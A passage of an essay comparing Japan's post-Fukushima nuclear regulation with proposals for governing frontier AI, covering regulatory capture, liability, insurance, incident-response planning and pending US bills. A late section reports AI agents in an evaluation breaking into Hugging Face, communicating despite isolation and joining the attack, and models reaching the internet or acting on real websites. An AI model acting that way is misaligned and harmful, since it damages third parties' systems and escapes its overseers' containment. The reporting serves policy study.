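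May and Blandford also wrote the conclusion to *Learning from a Disaster*. Its abstract covers the difficulties of transnational learning and criticises Japan's overreliance on rigid standards in emergency planning, which they trace to the safety myth. They had already suggested remedies in the 2012 paper:

- Countries that export reactors could agree to license only designs that meet modern safety standards.
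- Governments could strengthen cooperation among their regulators, and perhaps set standards for how independent a regulator must be.
- Investors and insurers could use their financial leverage to demand safer plants.

They admit that nobody has a full solution, partly because companies that need to cooperate on safety also compete for customers. These ideas might not have helped much at Fukushima. Export licences would have come decades too late for reactors from the 1970s. Insurers had little at stake, because Japan's compensation law allowed the government to step in once damages passed 120 billion yen (about $1.5 billion at the time). An international standard for regulators' independence looks more promising, since NISA would plainly have failed it.

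Blandford and May most admire the model of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US utilities set up after Three Mile Island. INPO rates how well each company runs its plants. It keeps the ratings private so that criticism can be frank, but the plants' performance, including every incident, is public. Insurers charge higher premiums to companies with bad ratings. The worldwide equivalent, founded after Chernobyl, mostly shares information and has no real authority. Japanese utilities created their own version, the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, in 2012.

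### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

The government replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in September 2012. The NRA belongs administratively to the Ministry of the Environment, but the law lets it make its own rules, whereas the Nuclear Safety Commission could only advise. The NRA's first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, said the agency's most important task was to restore trust in nuclear regulation.

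| | Before September 2012 | Under the NRA |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | METI | Environment |
| Old plants and new standards | Operators made voluntary back-checks | Operators must backfit, and the NRA can stop a plant or cancel its licence |
| Severe accidents | Operators chose their own measures | Binding standards |
| Operating life | No fixed limit | 40 years, with one extension of up to 20 (rules changed in 2023) |

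The new standards require several different kinds of power supply and core cooling, so that a single cause cannot disable them all. To prepare for an aircraft attack, operators must have portable equipment with connection points spread around the site, and a permanent emergency facility as backup. These attack requirements overlap substantially with the B.5.b measures.

The power to order backfits is probably the most important change, because a regulator that can apply new knowledge to old plants no longer has to pretend that its earlier approvals were perfect. The NRA has also used its powers. When Asia Pacific Initiative surveyed the industry in 2020, nine reactors had restarted since the accident, but two of them, at the Sendai plant in southern Japan, were idle again because their owner had missed the deadline for the emergency facilities required by the new rules. NISA, by contrast,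 had let TEPCO miss a deadline by years without penalty.

Kurokawa and Ninomiya nonetheless call the changes cosmetic and say the structures of regulatory capture are still firmly in place. Some of their evidence is thin. Kurokawa reports hearing from unnamed international experts that Japan's requirements fall short of IAEA standards. An IAEA review in January 2016 found that Japanese inspectors lacked the freedom to go anywhere in a plant at any time. This was a serious weakness, but it came from the inspection law and does not show that the industry controlled the NRA.

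They are more convincing about the Diet, which was supposed to watch over the new regulator. By 2018 the lower house had called commission members to only one hearing, and the upper house had taken no substantial action. The lower house did set up an advisory board in 2017, chaired by Kurokawa. The law also requires the Cabinet to report to the Diet every year on its response to the commission (the provision is reproduced in the Cabinet Office's *Summary of Countermeasures for the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations*), but these reports do little good if legislators don't question anyone about them.

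### Independence and isolation

Suzuki makes nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks the NRA took the lesson about capture so literally that its independence turned into isolation. He describes its way of regulating as "homework", a word he borrows from Tsuyoshi Shiina, who worked for the Diet commission's secretariat. The regulator sets detailed tasks, the operator completes them, and a plant that passes counts as safe.

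Suzuki thinks this has several bad effects. The tasks are expensive, and George Apostolakis, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission at the time of the accident, told the investigation that the NRA was "really killing the industry". Operators have little reason to do more than the tasks require and little opportunity to suggest something better. Most seriously, the method works only if the regulator has thought of everything, and if people believe that it has, a new safety myth will have replaced Japan's old one.

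Suzuki finds the same habit in emergency planning. Local governments write evacuation plans that pass if they contain the right answers, so the governments are unprepared for anything the manual omits. Charles Casto, who led the US regulator's team in Japan after the accident, said that American regulators stop regulating in an emergency and help the operator get what it needs. He thought neither NISA nor the NRA could do this.

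Blandford and May independently support Suzuki's worry about complacency. They write that the long list of rules US regulators had written before Three Mile Island led operators to believe, sometimes wrongly, that a plant was completely safe if it met them. Suzuki's evidence from Japan is weaker, because much of it comes from interviews with utility executives, who would benefit from lighter rules, and former American officials, who might prefer their own system. His claim that the rules are too expensive is also separate from his claim that they miss dangers, since a regulator could make the rules less expensive and miss more dangers as a result.

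Tanaka defended the NRA's distance from the industry. He feared the public would become suspicious if regulators and operators met in private, so he wanted every discussion to be public. He argued that operators could not say anything "peculiar" with the public watching, and that if they merely went through the motions, people would notice and the operators would lose credibility. His position was close to what the Diet commission had asked for, since its criteria for a new regulator included transparency and a ban on stakeholder involvement.

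Suzuki replies that a company the public distrusts can hardly ask for a rule change publicly, even a sensible one. This is a fair point, and Blandford and May also think early discussions of a design or procedure have to be private to be frank. But INPO shares its ratings only within the industry, and utilities can criticise each other privately in this way while their regulator keeps its own meetings public. Japan can therefore get franker discussion without giving up Tanaka's rule.

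The NRA itself may not always have followed the rule. Suzuki cites press reports that its members settled their policy on volcanic ash at Kansai Electric's plants in a private meeting with regulatory officials before the public session. He treats this as collusion with the government. If the reports are right, they suggest that the public debate was partly for show, but they are weaker evidence that anyone outside the NRA dictated the decision.

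Suzuki wants the regulator to set goals instead, such as requiring an operator to prevent harm to residents in an accident. The operator would work out how to do this, and the regulator would check the plan and license it. His model is Japan's Financial Services Agency, which discusses with each bank how its business is likely to develop and where it might later fall below minimum standards.

The main difficulty with regulating by goals is that Japan had already left severe accidents to the operators' judgement before 2011. Tohoku Electric used that freedom well at Onagawa, but TEPCO did not. Suzuki's proposal is stricter, because the regulator would have to approve each plan. But judging whether an unfamiliar plan will work takes more expertise than checking the height of a wall, and Suzuki himself argues that capture starts with the operator's greater expertise. Goals therefore seem safest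 when they supplement a core of fixed requirements, such as watertight backup power, and when the regulator has enough skilled staff to reject a bad plan.

### The NRA's record since 2020

The NRA's later decisions test its independence better than its founding law does. In November 2024 it formally refused to let Unit 2 at the Tsuruga plant restart, its first refusal under the new standards, because the owner, Japan Atomic Power, could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. The NRA had earlier halted its review after discovering that the company had altered its descriptions of rock samples from the site. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that regulatory capture survived the reform intact.

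The Hamaoka case is less reassuring. In January 2026 the plant's owner, Chubu Electric, admitted that it might have chosen earthquake data improperly when it calculated how much shaking the plant must withstand. The NRA suspended its review of the plant, but it had broadly accepted the company's figure in 2023 and learned of the problem from a whistleblower. The NRA was willing to act against a large utility once it knew, but it still depended on the utility for the data. Fully public meetings do not help much with this, because an audience cannot see which data a company has left out.

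The NRA has also given up some authority to the government. In 2023 the Diet moved the limit on reactors' operating lives from the nuclear safety law to an electricity law that METI administers. Operators can now apply to run a reactor beyond 60 years by excluding time it was shut down for reasons such as safety reviews. The NRA still checks whether ageing reactors are safe, but it argued that how long the country uses them is a question of energy policy. Its members approved the change four to one. Akira Ishiwatari, the geologist who led the review of Tsuruga, voted against it, objecting that no new scientific or technical finding justified it.

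## How writers on AI governance use Fukushima

Writers on AI governance do not appear to have used Blandford and Sagan's *Learning from a Disaster*. A few cite the Fukushima accident or the inquiries into it, usually in a sentence or two.

Writers on AI governance draw on other parts of nuclear history far more often than on Fukushima. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear precedents, and her discussion of them never mentions Fukushima. Most of the works are about weapons and diplomacy, including physicists' attempts to keep fission research secret and the IAEA as a model for an international AI agency. A smaller and newer group is about making AI safe within one country. Fukushima is most relevant to this group, because a civilian industry and its domestic regulator failed there.

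### Models taken from working regulators

Hatz finds the work on domestic safety quite optimistic. Researchers in this area study agencies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration, and suggest that AI regulators could adapt methods that already work. Several, including Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), want a single outside body with a clear mandate to oversee AI. Researchers in this group also want the regulator to have deep technical expertise.

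Japan's scattered responsibilities and outmatched regulators partly support both ideas. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was already a separate, specialised agency when it overlooked foreign experience relevant to Davis-Besse.

Another proposal in Hatz's review is "affirmative safety", in which a developer must show that its activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance. Fukushima shows how such a rule could fail. TEPCO calculated that its plant was safe from tsunamis, and NISA did not check the assumptions. An AI developer could similarly show that a model is safe against every kind of misuse its staff thought to test. Someone outside the company has to be able and willing to question its assumptions.

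### Formal compliance and uncomfortable knowledge

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses Fukushima more directly. It argues that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, should document how they manage risk. Its account of Japan relies on research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that nuclear governance before the accident encouraged "automated decision making" and the "strategic overlooking" of "uncomfortable knowledge". People followed the formal procedures while serious safety problems persisted.

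Kierans and colleagues don't describe how this happened at the plant, but TEPCO's handling of its 2008 tsunami simulation fits well. TEPCO planned to consult the civil engineers' society, which sounded like proper procedure, but it left the generators where they were.

Some writers on AI governance fear that AI companies could repeat the pattern seen at Fukushima, especially if a company uses its most advanced models internally for a long time, where outside regulators cannot see them. They propose strengthening the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies would record how they dealt with safety problems and why they accepted particular risks, as well as whether they complied with the rules. They would also have to rely less on automatic procedures for decisions about risk and consult people with different kinds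 of expertise.

A company could fill in these records mechanically, like any others. Kierans and colleagues recognise this danger but hope the law will give companies a reason to take the work seriously. American courts can find a company negligent even if it did what everyone else in its industry did. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat at fault for having no working radio receiver, although tugs commonly lacked one, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A voluntary standard could therefore help a court decide what was reasonable, and good records would help a careful company defend itself.

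TEPCO's fear of lawsuits, which helped turn it against new safety requirements, casts some doubt on this. A record of uncomfortable knowledge protects a company only if the company acts on it, and is otherwise damaging evidence. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives managers who do not intend to pay for a remedy a reason not to write the problem down, or not to look for it. Documentation would probably work better if a regulator could also order particular tests and see the results.

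### Insurance and shared reputation

Insurers could also put pressure on AI companies. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers when insurance makes companies more careful and when it makes them careless because somebody else will pay. AI companies may take too little care because an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage every developer's reputation, so a company that pays to prevent one shares the benefit with its competitors.

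Trout wants governments to require insurance against catastrophic risks in a way that encourages the creation of one specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Each developer would then have a financial stake in the others' conduct, a stronger incentive than a shared reputation. The idea resembles the arrangement Blandford and May admire at INPO, where a bad safety rating raises a company's premiums. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

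Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for companies taking less care because they expect a government bailout. Japan's compensation law created this risk for nuclear operators. Kierans and colleagues nonetheless see a model in the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps nuclear operators' liability, because AI companies might adopt strict standards in return for a similar cap. They admit that a cap does not limit the harm itself. A cap would also leave insurers with little reason to care about the worst accidents, which are the ones Trout most wants insurance to prevent.

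A shared reputation doesn't ensure that countries will share safety knowledge. Ding (2024), one of the works in Hatz's review, examines American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. It found that sharing complex technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The country receiving a safety lesson must also have an institution that wants to use it. NISA did not act on the B.5.b measures even though they came from an ally.

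### Planning the response before an incident

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) is about what happens after prevention fails. AI companies have published policies on when they will test a model or hold it back, but these contain much less about how developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would act together in an emergency. Mengesha thinks this is because of incentives, since the company that prepares bears the cost while everyone benefits.

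Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players could avert a catastrophe by contributing enough to a common fund. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know the threshold for catastrophe, even though they understood the stakes and would all have preferred to cooperate. AI developers also disagree about which risks are unacceptable and don't know what other developers would do.

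The proposed solution is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority:

1. An independent panel writes a set of emergency scenarios.
2. Each organisation files a plan that states what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it has set aside.
3. The authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and contradictions.
4. Drills and real incidents lead to new scenarios.

Organisations with good plans might get easier access to government contracts or computing power. They might also put up a bond, which they would lose if a trigger occurred and they did nothing.

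Mengesha draws on nuclear safety in general and cites the Diet commission only once, for a point about managing risk when trust is low. Fukushima would have supported the proposal well, because an official who compared Japan's separate plans for natural disasters and nuclear emergencies might have asked how staff would reach the off-site centre if an earthquake damaged the roads.

But Fukushima also shows how a registry could fail, because Japan already had plans on file. Mengesha accepts that organisations may file plans that they cannot or will not carry out, and that having plans may create false confidence. The proposal therefore includes regular tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a scenario. These would help, but they might not have revealed that the emergency power trucks could not connect to the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, because finding that out required trying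 to plug one in.

### Objections to the comparison

Critics say AI differs too much from nuclear technology for the comparison to be useful. In Hatz's account of the debate, they point out that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes faster than institutions can respond. Inspectors can count fuel rods more easily than copies of a program. People also agree less about the dangers of AI than they did about those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

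Kierans and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing AI to civilian power plants instead of weapons. Hatz replies more generally that an analogy can serve as a warning without being a template. Researchers can learn what to avoid from a failed policy, and when a successful policy would not transfer, they can learn from the differences.

This reply is a good defence of using Fukushima, but some lessons from the accident are more useful than others. Lessons about regulatory capture transfer more easily than those about design bases, because the conditions for capture can arise in any industry. Engineers at Fukushima could have consulted a thousand-year record of tsunamis in the sediment, but AI developers have no comparable record of what new models will do.

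TEPCO needed construction crews to move its generators, but an AI company can change a model on its own servers much faster. The company loses this advantage if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because other people can then run their own copies. According to the work that Hatz reviews, releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

Another difficulty is that AI harms often lack clear categories. Mengesha's examples are a cyberattack that disrupts a biology laboratory's safety systems and psychological harm that builds up slowly among vulnerable users. Nuclear officials do not have to agree on terms during a crisis, because the IAEA has a standard scale for incidents. Ortega, whose work Hatz reviews, suggests that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. This would cover foreseeable events, but not necessarily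 those that nobody has thought of. The emergency manuals at Fukushima Daiichi did not cover unforeseen events either.

The most serious objection is that an AI catastrophe might leave no second chance to learn. Mengesha says that nuclear and other regulators learned to coordinate through decades of practice, and that greater harm and shorter response times could make that kind of slow learning infeasible for AI. If that is right, a book about learning from a disaster is limited as a guide to AI governance.

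Blandford and May found that all three major nuclear accidents had precursors, which gave the industry chances to learn before anything melted down. AI regulators could study small failures in the same way. This works only if small failures resemble the large ones and somebody takes them seriously, and neither is certain for AI.

Drawing conclusions from very few cases is also a problem. Hatz reports that Ord (2022), who studied the development of the atomic bomb, warns that history offers no direct counterfactuals. Fukushima is somewhat better, because the same tsunami hit the Onagawa and Tokai-2 plants, where different precautions led to different outcomes. But all three plants had the same regulator, so these comparisons are more useful for learning about sea walls and generators than about regulators.

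### An AI regulator in the Commerce Department

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, which Transformer, an AI policy publication, describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

None of the AI governance writers above compares this arrangement with NISA's place inside METI, but the two are similar. The Commerce Department promotes American business, so an AI regulator there might answer to officials who want the industry to grow. However, the bills differ from the Japanese system in several ways.

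A power to block models would be much stronger than NISA's powers over existing plants. The new agency would also start with no past approvals to defend. It might not keep this advantage for long under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If a model the agency had approved later proved dangerous, officials would have to admit their mistake, something NISA's officials were reluctant to do.

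The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. This could narrow the knowledge gap that Suzuki considers the start of capture, although evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to share its point of view. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which resembles Japan's decision before 2011 to leave severe accidents to the operators' judgement. All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in force, so the public would still have some protection if the federal regulator were weak.

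The choice of department may also matter less than what officials believe. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), NISA's most fundamental failing was that it "appeared to believe that a major accident was simply not possible". A regulator with that belief would have done little better in another ministry. The American bills start from the opposite belief, since a power to block dangerous models only makes sense if such models could exist. Keeping that belief will be harder after several years without a disaster.

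### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been running them in a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident was far less serious than Fukushima, but it is a small test of whether the AI industry learns from its failures.

In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published what it called a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It found that agents which were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that hundreds had joined the attack. The Diet commission had a much wider task, because it examined the company and its regulator as well as the accident. An equivalent inquiry into the break-in would spend as much time on OpenAI's managers as on its agents.

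*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists OpenAI's new precautions. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These changes are substantial, but not all of them came promptly. OpenAI evidently had not closed off this kind of failure after the July break-in, because in September a research model gained limited internet access and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

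It is harder to tell whether other companies learned from OpenAI. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. It suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations in October, after finding problems of its own. Nuclear operators often behaved similarly. The flood at EdF's Blayais plant prompted EdF to act, but not TEPCO.

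### AI's effect on nuclear regulation

*Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) warns that using AI in nuclear plants could cause unexpected failures, create security weaknesses, and erode the skills of operators and regulators. Many nuclear rules were written in response to accidents, including Fukushima. The paper proposes a system for anticipating AI's effects so that regulators do not have to wait for another accident.

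Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) are more concerned about AI's demand for electricity, which they argue in *Fission for Algorithms* is weakening the independence of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk.

In the order, the government argues that the Commission has tried to protect Americans from remote risks without enough regard for the drawbacks, and that only two of the reactors it has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. The order also names AI among the industries that need more nuclear power.

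The complaint about delay should be taken seriously, because a slow review is not necessarily a careful one, as the NRA's long review of Hamaoka showed. But under a fixed deadline, the Commission must be free to refuse a licence if the applicant's data are still doubtful after 18 months, and a government that wants more reactors quickly has a strong incentive to discourage refusal.
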